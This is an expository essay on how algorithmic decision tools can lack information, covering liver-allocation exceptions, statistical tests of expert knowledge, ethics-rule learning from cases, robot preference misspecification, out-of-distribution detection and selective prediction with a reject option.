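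National review seems to have reduced the use of exceptions. After the board began work, the share of adult candidates with non-standard exceptions fell from 21.5% to 12.8% in Ahn and colleagues' data, and the share of children who had an active exception at transplant fell from 67.4% to 43.4%. *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* compares the 18 months before the board with a later period and reports that automatic approvals, which are based on fixed criteria, rose from 23% to 51%. The board is still fairly permissive with the requests it reviews. UPMC reports that 84% of the 4,179 liver-cancer requests that missed automatic approval between July 2022 and July 2024 succeeded. Those that failed tended to involve more aggressive tumours, so reviewers were considering whether a transplant would work as well as how urgent it was.

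The 2025 guidance should make approved scores more consistent, but it is less clear that it will make them more accurate. The committee based its usual recommendation partly on reviewers' existing decisions, in which the median approved score for the 13 conditions it considered was three points below the local median. If reviewers had been too generous, the new rule would continue that generosity and apply it more evenly. The committee plans to monitor the results and adjust.

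When most cases need an exception, the better remedy is usually a new score. PELD dates from 2000 and had not been updated for over two decades when the OPTN board approved changes to it and to MELD, the adult score, in June 2022, for introduction in July 2023. The new adult version, MELD 3.0, adds sex and albumin. It is too early to tell how much the new PELD will reduce the demand for exceptions among children. *Implementation of a Novel Multi‐Center Pediatric Liver Transplant Collaborative Network* covers transplants from May 2016 to December 2025, a period mostly before the new PELD. At the sites that joined the network, 72% of the children outside the most urgent categories received their livers on written, non-standard exceptions.

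Researchers could measure this only because the registry keeps each patient's laboratory score alongside the score that determined their place on the list. If an approved exception had overwritten the laboratory score, nobody could have shown that the laboratory score ranked the children better.

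## Checking past cases for information the tool lacks

Everyone in liver allocation knew which facts the exceptions were meant to account for. Often nobody knows what information a tool lacks, but past records can still show that something is missing. For each case, the records need to include the tool's inputs, an expert's decision and the outcome.

Doctors who predict better than any model trained on the same inputs probably have information the models lack. But doctors may have such information even if they predict worse, so comparing accuracy can miss it. Alur and colleagues give a simple example in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. The outcome is the sum of X, U and some noise. An algorithm uses the exact value of X but doesn't receive U. An expert sees both X and U but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can be more accurate overall, even though the expert's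 crude forecast contains information about U that the algorithm can never have.

### Swapping decisions between identical patients

Their test, ExpertTest, therefore doesn't ask who is more accurate. It starts from the null hypothesis

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

where Y is the outcome, Ŷ is the expert's forecast and X is the tool's inputs. In words, among cases with the same inputs, the expert's forecast tells you nothing more about the outcome. The test looks for evidence against this in four steps:

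1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, exchange the expert's two decisions but leave the outcomes where they are. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, and find how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the null hypothesis is true, swapping the expert's two decisions within each pair should make no systematic difference to accuracy, so the real decisions should look like another shuffle. If the real decisions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffles, the expert was probably using information outside X.

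Suppose two bleeding patients have identical readings. Doctors admit the first, who turns out to need a procedure, and send home the second, who recovers without trouble. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. If the doctors had instead sent home the first and admitted the second, swapping would correct both errors. If they had made the same decision for both patients, or if both patients had the same outcome, swapping wouldn't change the number of errors. So only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ count as evidence. Every such swap adds or removes one missed bleed and one needless admission, so the result doesn't depend on which mistake is worse.

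### What emergency doctors knew

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They treated a decision to admit as a forecast of a bad outcome. That meant an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of the patients had one. The doctors did not do especially well against simple cut-offs on the Glasgow-Blatchford score:

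| Rule | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits | Other patients whom the rule sends home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

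The doctors lost accuracy by admitting many patients who turned out not to need admission, which is reasonable if a missed bleed is much worse than a wasted bed. The most accurate cut-off would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine variables. Swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have raised the number of errors in 42 pairs, lowered it in 2, and left it unchanged in the other 956. The p-value was 1/1001, the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give. The counts are much stronger evidence than that, since random swaps across those 44 pairs would produce as few errors as the real decisions less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors knew something that the nine variables did not include, even though a cut-off of 1 was right more often than they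 were.

The test needs many records. With 100 pairs, the count was 5 to 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a small hospital could easily run the test and find nothing. Using every possible pair gave 66 to 4, but 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly. Poor matches weaken the test because the expert may be responding to a recorded difference. When exact matches are scarce, an auditor can match patients on the total score instead of its nine inputs. Doing so on this data gave 36 to 3 for 1,000 pairs.

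The doctors may have known something that wasn't on the form, such as whether the patient took blood thinners or how ill the patient looked, or they may have used something already on it. The researchers matched patients on the score's bands, so a urea of 26 and a urea of 60 counted as identical. A doctor who worried more about the 60 would have appeared to have outside information. Finer bands would close that part of the gap without any new field.

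A second worry is that admission itself may cause the "bad outcome" it was supposed to predict, because a patient in a hospital bed may receive a procedure that the same patient would have managed without at home. Alur and colleagues think this problem is small, since a gastroenterologist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and the data include patients who came back after discharge (though only to the same hospital system). Admission would also have to have caused the outcome in more than thirty of the 42 pairs before the result looked like chance.

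*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) repeats the analysis on a random 80% of the same records and again concludes that the doctors add information that no function of the inputs could supply. Because the patients are the same, this is not independent confirmation. Repeating the analysis in a second hospital system would be a stronger test.

A positive result is evidence that the form lacks information, but it can't identify the next patient whose case depends on a missing fact, because the pairs stand out only once the outcomes are known. A hospital that wanted to know what its doctors had noticed could review the notes for those pairs instead of for all 3,617 patients.

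### Groups that no model can tell apart

Exact matching is no use for chest X-rays, since no two are identical. For such data, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* uses its looser definition of indistinguishable cases. In symbols, Alur and colleagues call a group of cases S *α-indistinguishable* for a class of models F if every model f in F satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

The method divides all cases into groups and then checks whether an expert's judgements still track the outcome within each group. It does this using covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.

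If they do, a theorem sets a minimum on how much the expert can add. It concerns a straight line fitted within a group to predict the outcome from the expert's forecast alone. The line's average squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance between forecast and outcome, minus a small allowance of 2α. In an invented example, half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and a radiologist correctly classifies three quarters of the sick and three quarters of the healthy. The covariance is 0.125, so the guaranteed gain is 0.0625 before the allowance. This lowers the error from 0.25, the error of a constant 50% guess, to about 0.19.

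The researchers tried this with eight leading models from a public X-ray competition and three radiologists, on 500 X-rays. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models at detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. But in 148 cases (29.6% of the sample), all eight models predicted atelectasis. Within that group, the radiologists' judgements helped distinguish patients who had the condition from those who didn't, which the models' identical predictions could not do.

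The phrase "nearly 30% of patients" overstates the benefit. The published rates imply that 42 of the 148 patients did not have the condition. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of them, but also cleared 17 of the 106 who had it. The radiologist was therefore right about 107 of the 148 patients, and the models were right about 106. Patients whom this radiologist cleared had about a 49% chance of having the condition, compared with about 79% for the others. The radiologist's opinion is therefore useful for adjusting a probability, but it would be a mistake to hand over the whole decision for this group to the radiologist.

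Nor does the result point to a missing input. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, just as the models did, so whatever they used was in the image and the models had failed to extract it. (The reference answer was also a majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share habits with the three.)

A second experiment more closely resembles a case where the tool lacks information. People looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had escaped. The models received only 33 features taken from each photograph, such as the number of people and the spread of ages. One model, built so that no shallow decision tree could improve on it much, was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best-performing set of human guessers. Yet among photographs that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still correlated with which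 groups had escaped. People could see faces and posture, which may not have been among the 33 features. However, the shallow trees were at most five levels deep, so a more complex model using the same features might also have found some of the information people used.

### When the advice changes the outcome

A radiologist's opinion doesn't change the state of a patient's lung at the time of the X-ray, but much professional advice is meant to change what happens next. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined such a case at Georgia State University, where software warned advisers about students at risk of dropping out and the advisers decided what to do.

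They call an adviser's action *expertly targeted* if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of information the software lacked, and that same information is why it works better for this student than it would for others. They prove that no amount of data on inputs, actions and outcomes can show by itself that actions were expertly targeted, by constructing two causal models that generate exactly the same data even though only one contains expertly targeted action.

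Suppose half the students at one university have long commutes that appear in no record. Advisers learn of the commutes in conversation and recommend compact timetables to these students. Of them, 90% return the next term, but only 50% would have returned without the advice. Students with short commutes get no timetable advice, and 60% of them return. At a second university, half the students ask for a timetable because they already intend to come back. Of these, 90% return and would have done so anyway, and 60% of the others return. Both universities have the same records, and both would pass ExpertTest easily. Only withholding the advice at random would show that it raised the return rate at the first university but not at the second. The Georgia State data came from a trial that randomised students to the whole advising programme, not to individual pieces of advice.

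The swap test still has some use here. Unless two effects cancel exactly, which is unusual, expertly targeted action leaves some dependence between actions and outcomes, so an action that shows none in a large sample probably isn't expertly targeted. The test has little power for rare actions, because in most pairs neither student received them. Schechtman and colleagues tested 20 kinds of action using records of 3,507 meetings with 424 students. They looked for negative associations as well as positive ones, since good advisers spend more effort on students in trouble. Five kinds of action passed the test. Helping a student develop a degree plan was associated with high grades, and recommending a schedule was associated with returning the next term. Correcting a schedule, warning about progress towards the degree and asking the student to book an appointment were all associated with lower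 grades.

These five make up 67% of all the actions that advisers logged, and the researchers say advisers plausibly used expertise to target them. That share is better read as an upper limit, because the p-values were between 0.040 and 0.050 after correction for multiple tests. The students' recorded inputs were also mostly fixed at enrolment, so an adviser who warned a student about failing last term's courses would seem to have private knowledge even though the university had the grades on file.

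The advisers' written notes are more convincing. One student had a health condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser chose classes in nearby buildings. Another had no books and had stopped attending. The notes also support the less flattering explanation, since some students came in to ask about next term's schedule and would presumably have returned whatever the adviser recommended. Advisers gave many different reasons for the same action, and most reasons appeared only a few times, so adding two or three fields is unlikely to fix the software.

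### Verdicts instead of outcomes

All these tests need an outcome that shows who was right, and there may not be one when the tool has left out a moral consideration. An auditor then has to rely on what experts decided.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, did something similar with calls to a child-abuse hotline. Existing software predicted whether the authorities would later remove the child from home. Call workers had to judge more broadly whether the child was at risk and someone should visit. Some children are in danger but can be helped at home, and a model that predicts removals will underestimate their risk. The gap in this case was in what the software predicted, not necessarily in the information it used.

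Only one worker had judged each call, so the researchers couldn't count how often workers agreed. Instead, they trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and measured how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model was confident and many workers had influenced the prediction, the researchers inferred that the workers would agree. They then trained a second model to predict the workers' decisions for those calls and the recorded outcomes for the rest. Workers consistently treated some calls as high-risk even though the removal-based model did not capture their risk, and the combined method was significantly more precise on those calls.

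Consistency among workers doesn't prove they are right, because they may share a mistaken belief or a prejudice against certain families. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the data alone can't rule this out. They suggest comparing how often the method would select families from different demographic groups, which could provide a warning sign but wouldn't be conclusive.

### Two identical cases with opposite verdicts

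If two cases have the same entries on a form, but people who considered each case in full reached opposite verdicts, either the form lacks something that matters or one of the verdicts is wrong.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program on this principle. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes how it derives ethical rules from cases that ethicists have already decided. The program starts with no list of relevant features. For each case, an ethicist enters two possible actions, the features that matter, the degree to which each action has them, and which action is better. The program subtracts one action's degrees from the other's and searches for the most general rule that fits every verdict so far. When two cases have the same degrees but opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both, and the program reports a contradiction. If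 the ethicists stand by both verdicts, they have to add a feature that differs between the cases or allow a wider range of degrees for an existing one.

Two of their driving cases show both repairs. In each, a car can take control from a speeding driver. In the first, the driver is taking a passenger to hospital, and the car should leave the driver in charge. In the second, the driver is far above the limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. The cases would look identical if the record held only the driver's autonomy and whether the driver was speeding. The program's actual record distinguishes them in two ways, by including a feature for preventing harm to people and by recording degrees of speeding.

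The two women who refuse an operation, only one of them under pressure from her son, are another such pair. But the verdicts have to come from people who knew the whole case. An ethicist who saw only the form would reach the same verdict for both women, so the verdicts would not conflict.

GenEth detects that something is missing, but a person has to work out what. People are good at finding some difference between any two cases when they are told to look for one, so the proposed feature needs checking on cases other than the pair that prompted it. One way is to change only that feature in a third case. If nobody can name a difference that passes this check, it is more likely that one verdict was a mistake or that ethicists disagree.

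The developers tested the rules GenEth learned by putting 28 questions from four domains to five ethicists. The ethicists agreed with the program on 123 of 140 answers (88%), and the majority agreed with it on every question. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, because about 60% of the questions came from the cases used to build the rules, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that ethicist, agreement was 95 of 112 answers (85%). The test also measured only whether the finished rules were acceptable, not whether contradictions had uncovered the right features. The most disputed domain was whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment, which is where a hospital's ethics form would need the most help.

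Exact contradictions are also rare unless the form is short. Even if each of METHAD's twenty inputs had only two possible values, there would be more than a million combinations. An auditor would have to look for near matches instead, but the small differences between them might explain the opposite verdicts.

### Corrections that no weighting can explain

A method from robotics works without matching cases. It checks whether any weighting of the known features would explain what a person did. For example, a robot arm is carrying a cup to a table, and a person pushes the arm to change its path. The robot models the person's preferences as a weighted mix of three features: moving efficiently, staying close to the table and keeping away from a laptop. It uses the push to estimate the weights. If the person wants the cup kept away from their body, no set of weights is right, but an ordinary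 learning method will still pick the least bad set and change the robot's behaviour to match.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, added a second unknown, a confidence parameter β. The robot assumes that

P(action | θ, β) ∝ e^(−β·C(action; θ))

where θ is a set of weights and C is how costly the action looks under those weights. With β at zero, the person acts at random. With a large β, the person nearly always picks the cheapest action. For example, if two paths cost 1 and 3, the person takes the cheaper one 50% of the time when β is 0, 88% of the time when β is 1, and 99.8% when β is 3.

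Most methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the weights, θ. If a person deliberately takes a path that looks costly under every set of weights, the robot can account for it only with a low β, as though the person were moving at random. The robot can raise a flag when the most probable β falls below a threshold for *every* θ. The low value means the robot's features don't explain the person's behavior, though the person may be acting sensibly.

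In the first experiment, 12 people guided the arm while it held a cup of coffee. When they tried to avoid the laptop, a known feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which was not among the features, confidence was low for every set of weights.

The researchers then changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop. For those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop, because a known feature correlated with the missing one. Paths that avoided the body but passed near the laptop still produced low confidence. The robot also made the opposite error. People asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height immediately, so a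 known feature seemed to explain their movements poorly until the robot had received several demonstrations.

When a person pushes the robot in the middle of a task, the robot has to estimate β quickly. It does this by comparing the force the person used with the least force that would have produced the same change in a feature its model includes. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but twisting takes more force than is needed to lower it that far, so the estimated β is small. In recordings from another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

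A third group of 12 corrected a robot that was learning as it went. When their corrections concerned a feature the robot didn't know, the version that estimated β ended up closer to the intended path than the version with a fixed β. When the robot knew the feature, the two versions did equally well. Participants' ratings of unwanted learning also differed between the versions, but their ratings of whether the robot did the task as they wanted did not. The lack of difference in the second rating would be expected, because detecting a correction it can't explain doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

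A hospital could run a similar check on doctors' overrides. Suppose a doctor admits one bleeding patient and sends home another whose readings are the same or worse on every input. No sensible set of weights on the nine variables explains both decisions, so either the doctor made a mistake or something outside the score mattered. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone might respond to a correction it can't explain by stopping to ask for clarification, while an assistive robot might ignore it. An advisory tool that ignored such overrides would discard the ones most likely to reveal an omitted variable.

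The laptop problem would also carry over. Patients on blood thinners often have lower haemoglobin, so a program that studied doctors' admissions could attribute the drug's influence to haemoglobin and fail to detect that the drug matters. Bobu and colleagues expect this to get worse as the set of possible explanations grows, because a more flexible model can fit almost any single correction. A large and varied collection of corrections then exposes the gap, because no single set of weights can explain them all, even though each can be explained separately. A hospital would need overrides by many doctors, covering many kinds of patient, including people on blood thinners whose haemoglobin is normal.

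## Detecting unusual inputs

An audit examines closed cases, whereas out-of-distribution (OOD) detection works when a new patient arrives, before anyone knows the outcome. Software compares the patient's readings with those of earlier patients and raises an alarm if they look unusual. This requires no outcome data or expert, and takes so little computation that it can run on every case. However, it can miss a patient who is an exception but whose readings look ordinary.

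A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes this as sorting inputs into two classes, in-distribution (similar to the training data) and out-of-distribution (OOD). Inputs far from the training data are easy to detect, but those close to its edge, which researchers call near-OOD, are hard.

### Three scores

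A classifier gives each possible label a raw number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The *maximum softmax probability* is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, and a low value counts as suspicious. Suppose a classifier knows aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and a photograph produces logits of 1, 5 and 0. The exponentials are 2.7, 148.4 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98. A second photograph produces logits of 2, 2.5 and 1.5, and its highest probability is 0.51. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 flags only the second photograph.

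The *energy score* uses the same logits but keeps something that softmax discards. In its usual form it is

E = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

and a higher value is more suspicious. The two photographs have energies of −5.0 and −3.2. If all three logits of the first photograph were 3 lower, "cat" would still have a probability of 0.98, but the energy would rise to −2.0. The score can therefore flag an input that fits every label poorly, even if one label fits much better than the rest.

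*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an input lies from the average, allowing for how much each variable varies and how the variables move together. With x as the input, μ as the average and Σ as the covariance matrix, the squared distance is

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

For two variables with correlation r, where the input is a and b standard deviations from the two averages, this becomes

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

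In an invented example, bleeding patients have an average systolic blood pressure of 130 (standard deviation 20) and an average pulse of 80 (standard deviation 12). The correlation between the two is −0.5, because the pulse tends to rise as blood pressure falls. Two patients both have a blood pressure of 90, but one has a pulse of 104 and the other 56.

| Patient | a | b | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure 90, pulse 104 | −2 | 2 | 5.3 |
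| Pressure 90, pulse 56 | −2 | −2 | 16 |

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 95% of patients have a d² below 6, so an alarm set at 6 goes off only for the second patient. A range check would treat both patients alike, since each of their readings is two standard deviations from its average. In a neural network, developers usually measure the distance from the input's *features*, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, to the nearest class average.

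### Domains of applicability in toxicology

Toxicologists have worked with a version of this idea for decades. They use formulas that predict, for example, how poisonous a chemical is to fish from its structure and properties. The OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) ask for every such model to have a defined domain of applicability. The OECD explains in a note that such models are reductionist and so inevitably work only for some structures, properties and mechanisms.

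The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) uses alcohols to illustrate a domain. A chemist who knows the narcotic effects of ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol can predict the effect of pentanol, whose molecular weight falls among theirs. Methanol is lighter than all five and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain. With several properties, the simplest domain is a range for each, but these ranges can allow combinations that appear in none of the known cases. For example, a set of patients may include none with both low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

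A common alternative is *leverage*, which measures distance from the centre of the training set. For a model with one input, the leverage of a chemical with value x is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where n is the number of training chemicals and x̄ is their average. The usual warning level is 3p/n, with p equal to the number of inputs plus one. One model in the guidance predicts toxicity to a small fish, the fathead minnow, from a single measure of how readily a chemical dissolves in octanol rather than water. It has 86 training chemicals, so the warning level is 6/86, or 0.07, which a chemical reaches at about 2.2 standard deviations from the average. Six of the 86 exceeded it, as did two of eight test chemicals. (Leverage is Mahalanobis distance on another scale, since h = 1/n + d²/(n − 1).)

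A chemical can have low leverage and still be far more poisonous than predicted, because it acts through a mechanism that the model lacks. The guidance gives the example of esters, which normally have a mild narcotic effect on fish. Adding a halogen atom to a plain hydrocarbon chain does not change how the chain acts, but a halogen right beside an ester's carbonyl group lets the molecule react with large molecules in the body, which makes it drastically more toxic. The OECD considers missing these chemicals a limit of every statistical method based on such properties, and suggests improving the model or writing an exclusion rule once they are discovered.

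### What the scores measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that image classifiers have the same problem. Feature-based scores such as Mahalanobis distance measure how far an input's learned features are from those of the training data. Uncertainty-based scores such as maximum softmax probability measure how unsure the network is about which known label applies. Neither kind of score measures whether the input belongs with the training data.

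In one experiment, a network was trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks until it was right 95% of the time, then shown dogs. Its training hadn't required it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the features of the dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an area under the curve (AUROC) of 0.537, the same measure of ranking used in the study of bleeding patients on antithrombotic drugs. This means it scored a random dog as more unusual than a random picture from the known classes only about 54 times in 100.

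Uncertainty did no better in a similar test, where a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks. Conversely, photographs that contain several objects make a classifier unsure even when they come from the same collection as its training data. Across 14 larger image models and three sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold on maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

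Li and colleagues found even higher rates for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, tests using uncertainty-based scores accepted about 95% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The 95% rate may not be a failure, because the captions pose the same task as the training data and the model may have judged many of them correctly.

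To find out how well any detector could do, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar features, whereas a real detector has only the familiar ones. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder image sets, so the network's features must lack some of the information needed to tell them apart. The researchers also tried Mahalanobis distance on only the combinations of features that best distinguished a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average, but choosing features to suit one set made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kinds of unfamiliar images will appear can't know which features to choose.

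Increasing scale improved detection slowly. On the hardest image set, the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error that no feature-based detector could remove. *Outlier exposure*, which trains the network to be unsure about strange images, improved detection of most new classes. But it also cut accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% when the images were blurred or came from a different source, which makes it a bad tradeoff for a hospital that has just bought a new scanner.

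Adding an "other" class had a narrower benefit. One network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly put bottles and cans in "other" but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, a detector trained on examples of patients who take warfarin might recognise patients on similar drugs, but there is no reason to expect it to notice a son pressing his mother to refuse an operation.

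### Replies and newer methods

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone if a gap of some minimum size separates the two groups. They accept that perfect detection is impossible when the groups overlap. They suggest that practical methods may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have helpful properties like such a gap.

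Two methods from 2026 aim to give the detector more information. *Catalyst* (2026) recovers statistics that an image network normally discards when it condenses its features, and outperforms recent competing methods. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses features from large pretrained models, which have learned far more than how to tell cats from trucks. Both methods partly address the complaint about the dogs, but neither can identify which differences matter to the user.

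*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports the criticism with experiments on documents, images and text. Across 19 settings, a classifier given labels for which examples were unfamiliar separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without those labels matched its performance.

The study began after a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than chance, on a set of scanned documents. The detector was supposed to flag memos as unfamiliar, but its training data included memos, so it correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran retrained the model without memos, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

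### Why a patient on warfarin sets off no alarm

Patients on blood thinners are in the same position as the memos. Bleeding patients have been taking these drugs for decades, so any large sample of past patients includes many who took them, and the detector learns to treat their readings as normal. These patients are therefore not out of distribution in the strict sense, even though the form doesn't record their medication.

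Suppose a hospital avoids this by fitting the detector only to patients who take no blood thinners. Suppose also that haemoglobin averages half a standard deviation lower in patients who do take them, with the same spread. A program designed to flag low haemoglobin could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.64. A detector that measures distance from the average in either direction reaches only 0.54, because it scores unusually high haemoglobin the same as unusually low haemoglobin.

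If the hospital sets the threshold so that 5% of patients not taking the drugs trigger an alarm, about 8% of those taking them will too. Among 1,000 patients, 50 of whom take the drugs, that means about 4 correct flags, 48 false flags and 46 missed patients. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 46 but also produce many more false flags.

### When detection does help

Detection works better when the missing fact leaves a trace that the tool ignores. Beta-blockers, a common type of heart drug, slow the pulse and can hide the racing heart that usually accompanies heavy bleeding. They could explain the patient with a blood pressure of 90 and a pulse of 56. The Glasgow-Blatchford score gives two points for that blood pressure and one more for a pulse of 100 or more, so this patient gets two points from these readings and the patient with a pulse of 104 gets three. The score makes the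 patient with the slow pulse look safer, but the Mahalanobis alarm flags the odd combination. The alarm doesn't show the cause, and it would also go off for a fit young woman whose pulse and blood pressure are naturally low.

A new population is easier to notice. If a hospital opens a dialysis unit, many patients will arrive with high urea because of kidney failure, which is not an input to the score. Software can also compare whole groups, which is much more sensitive than checking patients one at a time. Suppose the share of patients on blood thinners rises from 5% to 50%, and their haemoglobin is, as before, half a standard deviation lower on average than other patients'. Average haemoglobin across the whole group then falls by 0.225 standard deviations. In a group of 400 patients, chance usually moves the average by about 0.05, so the fall is more than four times the usual chance variation.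 The hospital would know it should recheck the tool, but not which patients were affected.

Even a whole population can change without the inputs showing it. Valdenegro-Toro points out that a cough with cold-like symptoms meant something different during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that a mosquito bite is more worrying in parts of Africa than on a summer holiday in Europe. A form that recorded only the symptoms or the bite would miss these differences.

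The most promising arrangement is a detector that reads something the main tool does not, such as the triage nurse's free-text note. Measuring how unusual the note is would be a poor way to use it, because a note can be unusual for its spelling or the patient's job, while an important detail such as "takes warfarin" is very common.

Some toxicology programs in the OECD's 2007 guidance use a better method. They split a molecule into fragments and issue a warning if any fragment never occurs in the training set. A hospital program could similarly split a note into facts and list those that have no box on the form. If the form had no box for warfarin, the program would list it no matter how common the drug was. It would also list the patient's job, so someone would still have to decide which kinds of missing facts matter.

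### Unusual cases that the tool gets right

An input can also be far from the training data and still get correct advice. Suppose a man has a haemoglobin of 40, a urea of 60 and a systolic blood pressure of 70. Few patients have readings like these, so any of the distance measures would raise an alarm. But these readings alone give him 15 points on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, and the advice to admit him is plainly right. Flagging him as a possible exception would be a mistake and could distract staff from an emergency.

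The OECD warns toxicologists that a prediction can be reliable for a chemical outside the model's domain and unreliable for one inside it. Its newer guidance, the *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), therefore has assessors judge reliability separately from whether the chemical is in the domain. They can check how well the model predicted known results for similar chemicals, and good predictions count in the model's favour even if those chemicals were outside its domain. A hospital could likewise check how the score performed for its most severely ill past patients and turn off the alarm where the advice had been consistently right.

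### What an alarm justifies

Under the OECD framework, assessors normally disregard a prediction for a chemical that is clearly outside the domain, unless someone can justify using it. Near the boundary, they base the decision on the other evidence of reliability. A prediction inside the domain must still meet other conditions to be accepted.

An advisory system can follow a similar rule when the alarm goes off. It can report which readings are unusual and which patients it compared them with, and warn that few similar cases support the estimate. For the patient with a pulse of 56, it could add a question about drugs that slow the heart. It should not report that the estimate is wrong or that a relevant fact is missing, because the alarm is not evidence of either.

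When no alarm goes off, the system can report only that the recorded readings resemble those of earlier patients. It should not tell staff that the case is within the tool's scope or that nothing relevant is missing, because the man on warfarin who scores 0 would not set off an alarm.

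## Withholding an answer when confidence is low

A system that uses selective prediction withholds its answer when its confidence is below a threshold, even if the input looks ordinary. For a classifier, the usual confidence score is the maximum softmax probability.

Two numbers describe how such a system performs, and *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Let s(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it withholds. Then

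coverage = P(s(X) = 1)

risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | s(X) = 1]

where f(X) is the answer, Y is the truth and ℓ is the loss. If every error counts as 1, this "risk" is just the error rate among the cases the system answers.

Suppose a classifier receives 500 cases. Its confidence is 98% in 300 of them, 92% in 150 and 60% in 50. If it is calibrated, it will make about 6, 12 and 20 errors in these groups.

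| Threshold (invented figures) | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost if a withheld answer costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 38 | 7.6% | 38 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 18 | 4.0% | 23 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 6 | 2.0% | 26 |

A higher threshold lowers the error rate but leaves more cases for somebody else, so the best threshold depends on what a withheld answer costs. C. K. Chow set out the optimal rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea back to Chow's work of 1957. Let an error cost 1 and a withheld answer cost c. If the most probable class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Withholding is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so *Chow's rule* is to withhold when

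p < 1 − c

For a yes-or-no question, p is never below 0.5, which is why *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty* (2025) restricts c to values between 0 and 0.5. With c at 0.1, the tool predicts no bad outcome if the estimated risk is 10% or less, predicts a bad outcome if it is 90% or more, and withholds in between. (The rule treats a missed bleed and a needless admission as equally bad. A hospital that disagrees can give them different costs, which moves the two cut-offs.)

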